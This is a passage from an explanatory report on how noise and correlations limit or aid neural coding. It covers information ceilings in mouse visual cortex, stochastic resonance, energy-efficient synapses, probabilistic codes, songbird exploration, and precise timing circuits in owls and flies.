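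Even that floor depends on the neurons within a group being alike. If two of them share the same noise but one responds more strongly to the tilt, subtracting the weaker response from the stronger removes more noise than signal. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues make this objection to the 1994 argument in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021). Tuning in real cortex is more varied than Zohary and colleagues assumed, and in theory the information in a varied population can keep growing without limit as neurons are added, even when similar neurons have correlated noise.

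A reader that subtracts one group of neurons' activity from another's needs more specific wiring than one that adds all the activity together. It would pass the exchange test for two neurons in the same group, but it has to treat the two groups differently. Redrawing its connections at random would mostly cancel the signals along with the noise.

### Fisher information

To compare populations with any mixture of tuning and noise, researchers use Fisher information, which measures how well the responses distinguish a stimulus from one that differs slightly. For a single neuron it is

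I = (f′/s)²

where f′ is the change in the neuron's average response per unit change in the stimulus. The typical error of the best unbiased estimate is at least 1/√I. For example, if a neuron's average count changes by 0.5 spikes per degree of tilt, with a standard deviation of 5 spikes, I is 0.01 and the best estimate from that neuron alone will typically be wrong by 10 degrees.

When neurons are independent, their information adds up. A hundred such neurons give an error of 1 degree, and 10,000 give 0.1. When their noise is correlated, the general formula is

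I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ is the list of the neurons' changes and Σ is the table of their noise variances and covariances. This version, called linear Fisher information, applies when the responses are combined in a weighted sum, as in a unit of an artificial network. Inverting Σ amounts to choosing the weights that best cancel the shared noise.

With two neurons, the effect of a correlation is already surprising. Let each have noise of variance 1, and let their responses change by 1 and 0.5 per degree. The formula becomes

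I = (1.25 − c) / (1 − c²)

With independent noise, the two neurons together provide 1.25 units of information. A correlation of 0.5 lowers this to 1.0, the same as the first neuron alone, so the second adds nothing. At 0.8 the information is back to 1.25, and at 0.9 it is 1.84, because the second neuron has become a good measure of the first one's noise. *Strong, but not Weak, Noise Correlations are Beneficial for Population Coding* (Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern. Even a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can help in this way, so Kafashan and colleagues kept the untuned third of their cells in the analysis.

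The size of the average correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much a population can represent. In a space where each neuron has its own axis, that capacity depends on how closely the direction of the noise matches the direction in which the stimulus shifts the population's activity.

### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

No choice of weights can remove noise that mimics a change in the stimulus. If noise in the eye makes a grating at 45 degrees look like one at 46, each cortical neuron will respond as it would to a real grating at 46 degrees. No cell that receives input from these neurons can detect the error, however many of them it pools.

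In 2014 Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues worked out the consequences of such information-limiting noise. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, restate the result. If I₀ is the information the population would have without this noise, and e is the variance of the false shift in the stimulus, then

I = I₀ / (1 + eI₀)

However large I₀ becomes, I can never exceed 1/e. Taking reciprocals gives 1/I = 1/I₀ + e, where 1/I is the variance of the best estimate. More neurons can reduce 1/I₀ but not e. If the false shift is typically 1 degree, the typical error in the estimate from the 100 neurons of the earlier example is 1.4 degrees instead of 1, and with 10,000 neurons it is 1.005 degrees instead of 0.1.

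Information-limiting noise can arise in ordinary circuits. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* shows mathematically that it arises in a model network with noisy input, because the network responds to the noise exactly as it responds to the signal. Rumyantsev and colleagues find the same in a network with just two layers. Signals and noise pass through the same synapses, so adding cells to the second layer eventually produces only more copies of what the first layer sent.

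This harmful shared noise is also very hard to detect. In the example, a false shift of 1 degree adds 0.25 to the covariance of two neurons whose variances are about 25, which raises their correlation by only 0.01. If an experimenter repeats a stimulus 300 times, the measured correlation of any pair has a chance error of about 0.06. Other shared noise, which is much larger but harmless, hides the effect further. Researchers therefore look for the ceiling in large populations instead of searching for its cause in pairs.

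### Recordings from the mouse's visual cortex

The experiments use mice whose neurons contain a protein that glows when a cell has been active, which lets a microscope follow many cells at once. To find out how much information is lost to shared noise, researchers shuffle the trials, combining different neurons' responses from different repeats of the same stimulus. After shuffling, the neurons no longer vary together.

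Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded between 1,031 and 2,191 cells in each of five mice. The animals watched gratings tilted 30 degrees to the left or right, with 217 to 332 usable repeats of each. In shuffled data, the information about which grating was on the screen rose in proportion to the number of cells. In the real data it flattened, and the abstract puts the effect at populations of 800 to 1,300 neurons. A curve of Moreno-Bote's form fitted well:

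information from n real cells = information from n shuffled cells / (1 + kn)

with k about 0.0019. At 1,000 cells, shared noise had removed about two thirds of the information.

Most of the noise was harmless. The largest pattern of shared variation was about ten times stronger than any other, but it was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the neural responses to the gratings. A weaker pattern, usually the third largest, limited how well the gratings could be told apart. A decoder (a program that works out the stimulus from the recorded activity) that ignored correlations did almost as well as the best linear one, as expected if the damaging noise cannot be subtracted.

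Kafashan and colleagues recorded fewer cells, 273 to 386 at a time, in four mice watching faint gratings drift in eight directions. As more cells were included, the information they carried also grew more slowly than in shuffled data. Kafashan and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve and predicted that 95 per cent of the available information would require tens of thousands of neurons. The mouse's primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands.

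The figures "about a thousand" and "tens of thousands" are compatible because they describe different points on similar curves. In Rumyantsev and colleagues' average fit, information reaches half its ceiling at about 530 cells, two thirds at 1,000 and 95 per cent at 10,000. A curve that looks flat in a recording of 2,000 cells could still be a fifth below its ceiling.

In 2021 Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported recordings ten times as large, of about 20,000 neurons per mouse. When the gratings could have any orientation, a decoder that treated the neurons as independent was typically off by 2.3 degrees, while one that learned to weight them together was off by 1.0. They then showed five mice about 4,000 gratings, all between 43 and 47 degrees, and used a decoder to classify each as above or below 45 degrees. It was right three times out of four for gratings 0.34 degrees away from 45.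 Trained people need a difference of about 1 degree. The decoder's accuracy was still improving at the largest numbers of neurons and trials they used.

Two later studies drew different conclusions from those recordings, which are public. *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* (Le and Wei, 2026) randomly divides the neurons into two halves and decodes the stimulus from each half separately. Each half's error is the sum of the false shift that all the neurons share and an error specific to that half. If these specific errors are independent, the covariance of the two total errors equals the variance of the false shift.

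Suppose e is 1 square degree and each half's own error has a variance of 3. Each half will typically err by 2 degrees and the whole population by about 1.6, but the covariance between the halves will still be 1. The method can therefore estimate the floor while the error is still well above it. Le and Wei estimated the false shift at 0.82 degrees when the gratings could have any orientation, and at 0.26 degrees when the orientations stayed between 43 and 47 degrees.

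Moosavi and colleagues found no ceiling. They separated the noise in the recordings from Stringer's group into patterns across the population, ranked from strongest to weakest. The variance of the strongest patterns grew in proportion to the number of neurons included, as did the squared signal. Such patterns can impose a ceiling only if almost all of the signal lies along them.

To measure the overlap, they fitted a rule in which the share of the signal along a pattern is proportional to the pattern's variance raised to a power γ. If γ is 1, information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and if γ is 2, it levels off. In the mouse they describe in detail, the measured γ was 1.42, below the threshold of 1.86 above which information levels off. The values for the other four mice were also in the range where information keeps growing, both before and after a correction for the limited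 number of trials.

Even without a ceiling, information can grow slowly as neurons are added. In that mouse it increases roughly as N to the power 0.52. Halving the smallest detectable tilt would require a population about 15 times as large, compared with four times as large if the neurons were independent.

### Why the same recordings give different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from extrapolation. Suppose the true information grows as √N and an experimenter records between 500 and 2,000 neurons. A curve with a ceiling can match this growth exactly at both ends of that range and differ from it by at most 6 per cent in between. At 200,000 neurons, the two predictions differ by a factor of almost seven. More generally, Moosavi and colleagues point out that a good fit to a levelling curve does not establish a ceiling, because I₀ may itself grow more slowly than the formula's users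 assume.

Their own forecast has the same weakness, because they estimated γ from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons and assumed that the same power laws continue beyond that range. *Revisiting the high dimensional geometry of population responses* found that two successive power laws fit the pattern of responses to images in the mouse's visual cortex better than one does. That result concerns the signal and not the noise, but it is a reason for caution about extrapolating any power law.

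The method of analysis can also bias the result. Rumyantsev and colleagues had far more cells than trials, so they reduced each recording to the five dimensions that best separated the two gratings. Moosavi and colleagues applied a similar reduction to simulated neurons whose information had no ceiling, and found a false ceiling, because the reduction discards small noise patterns that carry much of the remaining information. However, Rumyantsev and colleagues also checked their result with another method, and reported a plateau even in the public data from Stringer's group.

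A plain decoding error also overestimates the limit in a small sample, because it includes noise that more neurons would remove. When Le and Wei used only about 1,000 cells from the large recordings, standard decoding suggested a limit of around 4 degrees, close to the values from the smaller experiments and several times larger than their own estimate.

The reviewers of Le and Wei's article welcomed the method, but the journal judged the evidence for its robustness "incomplete". One reviewer doubted that the halves' own errors are independent. Noise that a larger population could cancel may still affect both halves, and two decoders trained on the same trials may fit the same chance patterns. For example, when Stringer's group split its neurons in the earlier study and used the decoder that treats neurons as independent, the two halves' errors had a correlation of 0.65. But better weights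 cut the overall error by more than half, so much of the shared error was avoidable.

Another reviewer asked about the number of trials. With fewer trials, Le and Wei's estimate for the narrow range of gratings rose from 0.26 to about 0.6 degrees. The estimate of 0.82 degrees came from an experiment with only about a dozen trials per degree, so it might also fall with more trials.

The effect in dispute is also small. If a decoder's errors follow a bell curve and it is right three times out of four at 0.34 degrees, its typical error is about 0.5 degrees, which gives a variance of 0.25. A false shift of 0.26 degrees contributes only 0.07 to that variance. The rest, almost three quarters, would still shrink with more neurons, so the absence of a plateau at 20,000 neurons is what Le and Wei's limit predicts.

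A rough extrapolation to 200,000 neurons gives a threshold of about 0.20 degrees under Le and Wei's limit and about 0.19 under Moosavi and colleagues' power law. The two forecasts differ clearly only for populations of a million or more neurons, more than a mouse's primary visual cortex has. For this stimulus and this animal, whether a ceiling would exist in an infinitely large population therefore makes little practical difference.

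There must be some ceiling on how much information the visual cortex can carry about a grating, because it cannot carry more than it receives from the eye. Moosavi and colleagues accept this, and say that their theory leaves out the limits of the retina and the finite number of neurons. Their result is better read as a claim that noise in the visual cortex does not impose a ceiling of its own within any range the data can test.

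### A clearer limit in the mouse's compass

The evidence for a ceiling is stronger for the mouse's head-direction cells, whose joint activity forms a ring of states, as in the fly. In the usual model, a bump of activity moves around the ring as the animal turns. Noise that pushes the bump along the ring shifts the activity of all the cells together, exactly as a turn of the head would.

Le and Wei applied their method to recordings of 100 to 200 such cells at a time in freely moving mice. They estimated a false shift of about 8 degrees, which varied little between sessions. The estimate stayed stable once they used more than 50 neurons, even though the ordinary decoding error kept falling as they added cells. The result fits the ring model, and 8 degrees is a large error for a compass. The estimate may be somewhat too high, since any mistake in the experimenters' record of head direction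 would also appear in both halves.

A brain can also average over time, but this helps little if the shared noise changes slowly. Le and Wei analysed up to 800 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that looked left or right. With 25 neurons, a decoder separated the two directions 2.3 times better when it used 300 milliseconds of activity instead of 20. They estimated that for the whole population, 40 milliseconds was almost as good as 300. The noise that remained after pooling over neurons was nearly the same from one moment to the next, so a longer window gave the decoder little new information.

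### Why a mouse does worse than its cortex

Kafashan and colleagues list behavioural studies in which mice needed differences of 6.6, 10 to 20, or 30 to 40 degrees to tell gratings apart. The decoder that read 20,000 neurons needed only 0.34 degrees. The stimuli and tasks differ, so the ratio is uncertain, but the mouse does about 20 to 100 times worse than its visual cortex would allow.

Rumyantsev and colleagues had seen no such gap. In a second experiment, they used gratings tilted 6 degrees either side of vertical. Their extrapolated ceiling implied that a mouse could just distinguish gratings tilted 2.4 degrees either side. They inferred a figure of 2.3 from behavioural tests of how fine a pattern mice can see, and called the agreement "probably fortuitous". If the larger recordings are right, the ceiling was too low and the agreement was a coincidence.

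The loss does not seem to happen in the next few steps of the visual pathway, because Stringer's group could decode orientation from higher visual areas almost as precisely, to 0.37 degrees. Ignoring correlations alone does not explain the loss either, because the decoder that treated neurons as independent was off by 2.3 degrees, still much better than most mice.

Learning from one trial at a time is not an obvious obstacle either. Stringer's group simulated simple decoders whose weights were adjusted after every trial, and tested them on gratings within 2 degrees of the boundary. A decoder adjusted using only whether its last answer was right reached 81 per cent correct, against 85 per cent for the best linear decoder. A cruder rule, which used each trial's correct label but not the decoder's errors, reached 66 per cent.

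Mice may just use poor readers. Stringer's group tested three such readers on an easier task, with gratings 5 to 30 degrees from the boundary. One used only the most informative neuron, another learned from one example on each side of the boundary, and the last chose the best of 100 random sets of weights. They scored between 65 and 90 per cent, much like real mice. Readers like these may suit an animal that has to learn quickly about many things and rarely needs to judge a tilt to within a degree. Rumyantsev and colleagues also doubt that a brain could learn the structure of its own noise well enough to decode optimally, since a scene almost never repeats exactly.

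In monkeys, noise shared among neurons may limit perception more than the brain's failure to use all the information those neurons carry. If each neuron's noise were independent and the brain pooled thousands of neurons, one neuron's fluctuations would hardly ever predict the animal's choice. Neuroscience News' *Output of Single Neurons Can Predict Behavior on Perceptual Tests* describes how Xaq Pitkow and colleagues compared a model in which the brain discards information with one in which shared noise limits the information available. In monkeys that judged slight movements to the left or right, some single neurons did predict the animals' guesses, and the data favoured shared noise. But single neurons could also predict choices if the brain discarded information by relying on only a few cells, so the case for shared noise depends on how well each model fits the data in detail.

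As with spike timing, the information a decoder can extract may differ from the information an animal uses. *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from a motion area and the prefrontal cortex while two monkeys made 41,106 judgements about moving dots. Both areas carried the same signals in different formats, and stimulating them changed the monkeys' choices in different ways.

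These results only partly support the statistical picture. Pooling does work in the visual cortex, where individually unreliable cells jointly specify a tilt to within a fraction of a degree. But reading the tilt that precisely requires a circuit wired to give suitable weights to thousands of neurons, and nobody has shown that a mouse has one. A mouse could perform as well as it does with much less, perhaps a modest pool and rough weights, so its performance is no evidence that it averages over tens of thousands of cells.

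Shared noise also makes a population more tolerant of damage. Suppose half the neurons die and the reader adjusts its weights to the survivors. With independent noise, the smallest detectable tilt grows by 41 per cent. If information increases with population size as it did in Moosavi and colleagues' mouse, the tilt grows by about 20 per cent. In a population ten times the size needed to reach half of a fixed information ceiling, it grows by less than 5 per cent. The deletion test is therefore easiest to pass when adding more neurons would help least.

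## When noise helps the computation

So far, this report has described noise as something a brain averages away or tolerates. Noise might also be useful, but people arguing for this often mix up three claims that need different evidence.

A brain tolerates noise if it performs about as well with the noise as without it. It saves energy by leaving noise in if more reliable parts would use more energy than the improvement is worth, so showing this requires measuring both the energy and the improvement. It computes with noise only if removing the noise, and changing nothing else, makes performance worse. Even then, the brain may need only variability rather than randomness, which would be the case if it performed just as well with a recording of old fluctuations in place of new ones.

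### The price of a reliable synapse

Synapses often fail to transmit, but some hardly ever fail, so evolution could apparently have made more of them reliable. The energy argument is that reliable transmission uses too much energy.

A synapse stores its transmitter in small packets called vesicles. If n vesicles are ready when a spike arrives, each is released with probability p, and each release changes the receiving cell's voltage by q, then

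average response = npq

variance of the response = np(1 − p)q²

With four vesicles, a release probability of one half and a q of 0.5, the average response is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 while keeping the average at 1 takes four times as many vesicles, each with a quarter of the effect.

*Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* (Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much more energy a synapse needs to be more reliable while its average response stays the same. Halving the standard deviation of the response multiplies the energy used for transporting vesicles by 4, for the filaments that hold them in place by 2.5, for their membranes by 1.6, and for pumping out the calcium that triggers release by 1.4.

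They then trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, using synapses with random noise and a penalty for reliability. A higher penalty led to noisier synapses and more mistakes. For the same total penalty, networks were considerably more accurate if each synapse could have its own noise level. Training then made synapses most reliable where a small error would most harm performance. The reliable synapses also tended to receive more frequent signals and to change more slowly during learning, which agrees with existing data from real synapses.

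Noise always reduced accuracy in these networks, and it remained only because removing it took a lot of energy. The result supports the claim about energy, but it isn't evidence that noise helps the computation.

According to measurements in *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, the synapse that carries signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, would transmit more information with larger currents. But at their actual size, the currents transmit the most information per unit of energy.

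The conclusion depends on which cells' energy use is counted. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* discusses a study by Lu and colleagues in which synapses that frequently release transmitter were more energy-efficient. That study counted only the energy used by the sending cell. The receiving cell uses far more, and including it favours synapses that rarely release transmitter.

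A harder objection is that a neuron could save energy by sending fewer spikes through reliable synapses. Suppose it sends about 1,000 spikes at random times, and only their number matters. The count typically varies by 3.2 per cent. If half the spikes fail at the synapse, about 500 get through and the variation rises to 4.5 per cent. Sending 500 spikes through a perfect synapse would be just as accurate, and would also save the energy used to send the other 500. But unreliable release has an advantage because one neuron's spikes reach thousands of synapses, and each synapse can have its own failure rate.

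The failures still don't have to be random. A synapse that transmitted exactly every second spike would also halve the number of releases, but would keep the variation at 3.2 per cent. Random failure may be easier for a cell to produce, and it may also be a by-product of something else. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* points out that earlier studies of synaptic failure ignored how a synapse's response changes with recent use. A synapse that rarely releases at first has room to release more often during a burst of spikes.

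### Noise that lifts a weak signal over a threshold

Stochastic resonance occurs when adding noise improves the detection or transmission of a signal. Suppose a unit fires whenever its input exceeds 1. A signal adds 0.8 to the input, so without noise the unit never fires. The table shows what happens when the input also includes noise that follows a bell curve. The signal is present half the time, and the last column gives the score of an observer who answers "signal" whenever the unit fires.

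| Standard deviation of the noise | Fires with signal | Fires without signal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 0% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2% | 66% |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| 5 | 48% | 42% | 53% |

A little noise sometimes pushes the signal over the unit's firing threshold but almost never reaches the threshold by itself. With too much noise, the unit fires nearly as often without the signal as with it.

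*Behavioural stochastic resonance across the lifespan* describes the same rise and fall in people's performance on detection tasks. *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion* cites experiments in which added noise helped receptors in muscle, skin and the inner ear respond to stimuli that were normally too weak. It also cites experiments in which noise improved people's thresholds for sights, sounds and touch.

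In all these experiments, the noise came from outside the system. If adding noise improves detection, the system's own noise must have been below the best level, so the results are weak evidence that the brain exploits its own noise. Better evidence would come from reducing the internal noise and finding that detection got worse. The inner ear has been suggested as a place where internal noise is useful, because the random motion of the hair cells' bundles may help them detect faint vibrations. In *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, McDonnell and Abbott (2009) say that the debate over whether the brain evolved to use random noise is perhaps the most important in the field, and that neuroscientists have mostly ignored it.

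McDonnell and Abbott also point out that the effect requires some part of the system to be set "suboptimally". In the example, the threshold is too high. If it were 0.4, the unit would detect every signal without any added noise. Even with the threshold at 1, a regular ripple would work better than noise. A ripple that alternately adds and subtracts 0.5 would bring the input to a peak of 1.3 with the signal and only 0.5 without it, so the unit would make no mistakes.

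The case for noise is stronger in a pool of identical units, where noise can help even when signals are above the threshold. *Stochastic Resonance with Colored Noise for Neural Signal Detection* credits this discovery to Stocks. Suppose 100 units all have a threshold of 1. Without noise, inputs of 1.1 and 1.4 both switch on every unit, so the pool's output doesn't distinguish them. If each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the inputs switch on about 58 and 79 units. But thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 2 would also separate the inputs, switching on about 55 and 70 units without noise. Real neurons differ from one another, so they may already get much of this benefit without noise.

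### One guess at a time, or all of them at once

A more ambitious theory treats variable activity as the way a brain represents uncertainty. People and animals often act as if they know how reliable their evidence is. Bayes' rule describes the ideal way to use evidence:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The prior is how probable each possibility was before the evidence, the likelihood is how well each one explains the evidence, and the posterior is how probable each one is after taking the evidence into account.

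Suppose a blurred edge has a 70 per cent chance of tilting left and a 30 per cent chance of tilting right. In neural sampling, the activity at any moment represents one of these possibilities, and over time it represents each in proportion to its probability, so about 70 out of 100 moments would represent a left tilt. The drawback is that an accurate estimate takes time. An estimate from five independent samples is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and one from 100 samples by about 5.

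In a probabilistic population code, a single pattern of activity represents the whole distribution. In a simple version, the pattern peaks at the most probable value and the number of spikes is proportional to certainty, measured as 1 divided by the variance. Suppose someone sees and feels a tilted ruler. The visual estimate is 10 degrees with a variance of 4, and the touch estimate is 16 degrees with a variance of 8. The visual population fires 20 spikes and the touch population 10. A third population that adds the two patterns fires 30 spikes, which represent a tilt of 12 degrees with a variance of 2.7. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the errors in the two estimates are independent and all tilts were equally probable beforehand.

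Variability has no function in a population code, but in sampling it represents uncertainty, so neural activity should vary more when the brain is less certain. Testing this prediction requires knowing what the neurons represent. *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) mentions an unpublished analysis of motion-sensitive neurons that found no extra variability when a stimulus's velocity was ambiguous. That counts against sampling if the neurons represent velocity, but sampling may predict something different if they represent the presence of particular fragments of moving pattern.

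Haefner and colleagues include proponents of both codes and of a third, in which each neuron's firing rate is its tuning curve averaged over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. They concluded that all three could explain most of the evidence, at least qualitatively, with the possible exception of activity in the dark. With no visual evidence, the posterior is the same as the prior. If the brain's model of the world is accurate, averaging the posterior over many natural scenes also gives the prior. A brain that samples should therefore produce the same mix of activity patterns in darkness as it does on average when the animal views natural scenes. In 2011, Pietro Berkes and colleagues reported such a match in the visual cortex of mature ferrets.

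Sampling directly predicts this match, which is harder to explain with the other codes. But the argument depends on the visual system treating darkness as an absence of evidence, when it could treat it as evidence of a dark scene. Some networks that use population codes also produce spontaneous bursts that resemble responses to stimuli.

A later test, *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* (Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli, 2025), looked at how neurons vary together. It started from the fact that nearby parts of an image often belong to the same object and share features such as contrast. Two neurons that respond to the same spot should therefore share uncertainty about its contrast. A larger image reduces that uncertainty, so their activity should become less correlated. For neurons that respond to separate spots, a larger image mostly reduces uncertainty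 that they don't share, so their correlation should rise.

Recordings from the visual cortex of four macaques agreed with both predictions. The average correlation fell from 0.109 to 0.089 for neurons that responded to the same spot, and rose from 0.047 to 0.052 for separated ones. The changes were much smaller than in the model, where one example pair fell from 0.96 to 0.78 and another rose from 0.08 to 0.28, but Farzmahdi and colleagues tested only the direction of the changes. They acknowledge that a familiar mechanism, in which neurons divide their responses by the activity around them, could also describe the results. Haefner and colleagues had warned that other codes often make the same qualitative predictions about correlations, because the posterior itself can vary from trial to trial.

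According to Kuo and Walker's *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026), nobody had run an experiment designed to distinguish the codes as of March 2026. They propose showing an animal mostly left-tilted gratings in some sessions and mostly right-tilted ones in others, then comparing its neurons' responses to the same grating. The responses should stay the same if early visual neurons represent only the likelihood, as in the classic population code, but shift with the prior if they represent the posterior. The two sets of gratings have to differ enough to change the animal's expectations but overlap enough to allow the comparison. Kuo and Walker give a way to calculate the best compromise, and show that recordings from a single context can't distinguish the codes.

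Their test would not establish that the brain samples, because a population code can also represent a posterior. Haefner and colleagues suggest switching off one brain area, an experiment that bears more directly on variability. Sampling predicts that connected areas would become less variable, while a population code predicts that their average activity would fall.

Sampling doesn't need true randomness either. Computers routinely draw samples using numbers from a deterministic formula, and a chaotic network could supply similar fluctuations. But a network that samples needs connections that make each pattern appear in proportion to its probability. It might look noisy in every recording and still fail the rewiring test, because new connections would give the patterns the wrong probabilities.

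### How young songbirds vary their songs

The best evidence for useful variability comes from birdsong. A young zebra finch learns by trial and error to copy an adult's song. One pathway in its brain produces the sequence of sounds and ends in a motor area called RA. A second area, LMAN, also sends signals to RA, but an adult can sing without LMAN.

In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) silenced LMAN in young finches by injecting a drug on both sides of the brain. Within about an hour the birds were singing nearly the same song every time. In six birds, the average score for syllable variability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, and all 25 syllables became less variable. The variability had returned by the next day. Injections into a neighbouring area had no significant effect on the sounds.

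Individual LMAN neurons also fired differently each time a bird sang. The average correlation between a neuron's spike trains on different repeats was 0.05, compared with 0.90 for motor neurons in adults. When Ölveczky and colleagues blocked the type of receptor that carries most of LMAN's input to RA, the song again became less variable.

Earlier experiments had shown that permanent damage to LMAN disrupts song learning. Lost exploration could explain this, but so could changes to the synapses in RA, which occur within days of the damage. *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* notes that LMAN also sends learned corrections to the pitch of the song, in addition to adding variation. A bird without LMAN might therefore fail to learn because it has lost these corrections.

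Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, tried to separate exploration from other variation. They played a burst of unpleasant noise whenever an adult finch sang a chosen syllable too low, or for other birds too high. In their model, the bird updates a correction to its pitch after each attempt:

new correction = (1 − δ) × old correction + α × R × ε

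Here ε is the exploratory deviation in pitch on that attempt, R depends on whether the noise followed it, α is the learning rate, and δ is a slow pull back towards the normal song. The correction gradually moves towards deviations that avoided the noise.

In 18 birds, exploration accounted for an average of 61 per cent of the variation in pitch. The rest came from a daily rhythm, slow drift and how recently the bird had sung the syllable. Only exploration seemed to help learning, since birds that explored more improved faster and the other variation made no detectable difference. In a separate group of 20 birds, damage to LMAN reduced the exploratory variance by 40 per cent on average but did not reduce the other kinds.

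Birds also adjust how much their songs vary. *Unsupervised Bayesian Ising Approximation for decoding neural activity and other biological dictionaries* reports that male songbirds vary their songs much less when courting a female than when singing alone, and that silencing LMAN makes solitary song about as steady as courtship song. Since birds can reduce this variability when courting, it is unlikely to be just a defect.

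Independent fluctuations in the many neurons that drive a muscle would mostly cancel, so noisy neurons alone would not make a song vary. In *A canonical neural mechanism for behavioral variability*, Darshan, Wood and colleagues (2017) proposed that RA neurons controlling the same muscle receive many of the same inputs from LMAN, so their fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. Recordings from singing finches fitted the model, with almost no noise correlation between neurons in LMAN but substantial correlation in RA. Shared noise limits what a visual population can represent, but in this circuit it allows the song to vary.

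The model also produced babbling. Apart from overall speed, its bursts of sound had the same distribution of lengths as those of three songbird species and human infants. As in van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky's chaotic networks, all the variation comes from interactions between the neurons. A bird could learn from chaotic fluctuations just as well as from the perfectly random exploration that Zai and colleagues assume, as long as the fluctuations were unrelated to the other changes in its song.

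## Circuits that depend on particular neurons and connections

LMAN makes a young finch's song vary, but another nucleus, HVC, keeps the song's timing steady. Each HVC neuron that sends signals to the motor area RA seems to fire at its own moment in the song. This timing system, the barn owl's hearing and several systems in the fruit fly are among the best evidence for the view that brains compute with precise circuits.

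### A clock for song and a map for sound

In 2002 Richard Hahnloser, Alexay Kozhevnikov and Michale Fee recorded these HVC neurons in singing zebra finches. An adult finch repeats a phrase that lasts up to about a second. Each neuron fired at most one burst per phrase, and each burst had four or five spikes in about 6 milliseconds. The burst came at the same point in the song on every repeat, to within about a millisecond.

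Different neurons burst at different points in the song. The leading explanation is that the neurons form a chain, in which each group excites the next. To test whether HVC sets the song's pace, Michael Long and Fee cooled it, which slows its neurons down. The song stretched by up to 45 per cent, but its sounds changed little. Cooling RA had no visible effect on the timing.

Even this clock does not depend on any single cell. If 20,000 neurons cover a one-second phrase and each is active for 6 milliseconds, about 120 are active at any moment. Losing one neuron, or swapping two that are active at the same time, would probably not disrupt the song. But swapping a whole group from the start of the phrase with one from the end would put both sets of sounds in the wrong place.

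The barn owl needs much finer timing to catch a mouse by ear in complete darkness. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by at most about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). This delay changes by roughly 2.5 microseconds per degree, and owls can distinguish directions about 3 degrees apart. So they detect changes of less than 10 microseconds in this delay, although a single spike lasts more than 100 times as long.

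In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit for locating sounds, and in the 1980s Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found one much like it in the owl's brainstem. Axons carrying signals from the two ears enter a nucleus from opposite sides and run across it, so the signals reach its cells in opposite orders. Each cell fires most when signals from both ears arrive together.

Suppose there are five cells in a row, and a spike takes 40 microseconds to travel from one to the next. If a sound reaches the left ear 80 microseconds early, the spikes arrive at these times, in microseconds:

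| Cell | From the left ear | From the right ear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 240 |
| 2 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 80 | 160 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 160 | 80 |

Cell 4 fires most, but cell 3 would fire most if the sound came from straight ahead. The circuit converts a time difference into the location of the most active cell, and it works only because each axon has the right delay at each cell.

Individual spikes can be much less exact. Suppose 100 axons from each ear converge on a cell, and their spikes scatter independently by 40 microseconds. The average arrival time from each ear then varies by only 4 microseconds. Shifting each spike separately by a few microseconds would have little effect, but delaying all the spikes from one ear by 80 microseconds would make the owl strike in the wrong direction. The owl pools noisy signals, as in the statistical picture, but in a circuit that depends on exact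 delays.

### How a fly sees which way something moves

A light-sensitive cell in a fly's eye responds the same way whichever direction a bright spot crosses it. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) lists three things any circuit needs to detect direction: inputs from at least two points, a difference in timing between them, and a non-linear way to combine them.

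Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt inferred such a circuit in 1956 from the turns of walking beetles. Call the signals from two neighbouring points A and B. Their circuit delays A by a time d and multiplies it by B:

output at time t = A(t − d) × B(t)

Suppose d is 50 milliseconds, and a spot takes 50 milliseconds to move from A to B. The delayed signal from A arrives just as B responds, and the output is 1 × 1 = 1. If the spot moves from B to A, B responds first and has stopped responding long before the delayed signal from A arrives, so the output is 0. A second circuit delays the signal from B instead. Subtracting its output from the first circuit's output gives a positive number for motion from A to B and a negative number for motion from B to A.

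Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed an alternative in 1965, based on cells in the rabbit's retina. In their scheme, the delayed signal cancels the other one instead of amplifying it, so the cell doesn't fire when something moves in the wrong direction. Borst and colleagues describe evidence that flies use both mechanisms. An earlier signal amplifies a later one on one side of the area a cell responds to, and suppresses it on the other side.

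The first cells in the fly's visual system to respond to the direction of motion are the T4 cells, which detect moving bright edges, and the T5 cells, which detect dark ones. Each comes in four subtypes, for up, down, left and right. All four subtypes of T4 receive input from the same types of cell through the same number of synapses, but the inputs are arranged differently on the dendrite. In the subtype that prefers upward motion, a cell type called Mi9 connects to the lower end of the dendrite, Mi1 and Tm3 to the middle, and Mi4, C3 and CT1 to the upper end. In the subtype that prefers downward motion, the inputs to the two ends are reversed. Swapping the connections at the two ends would preserve their number and strength but probably reverse the cell's preferred direction, so this circuit should fail the rewiring test.

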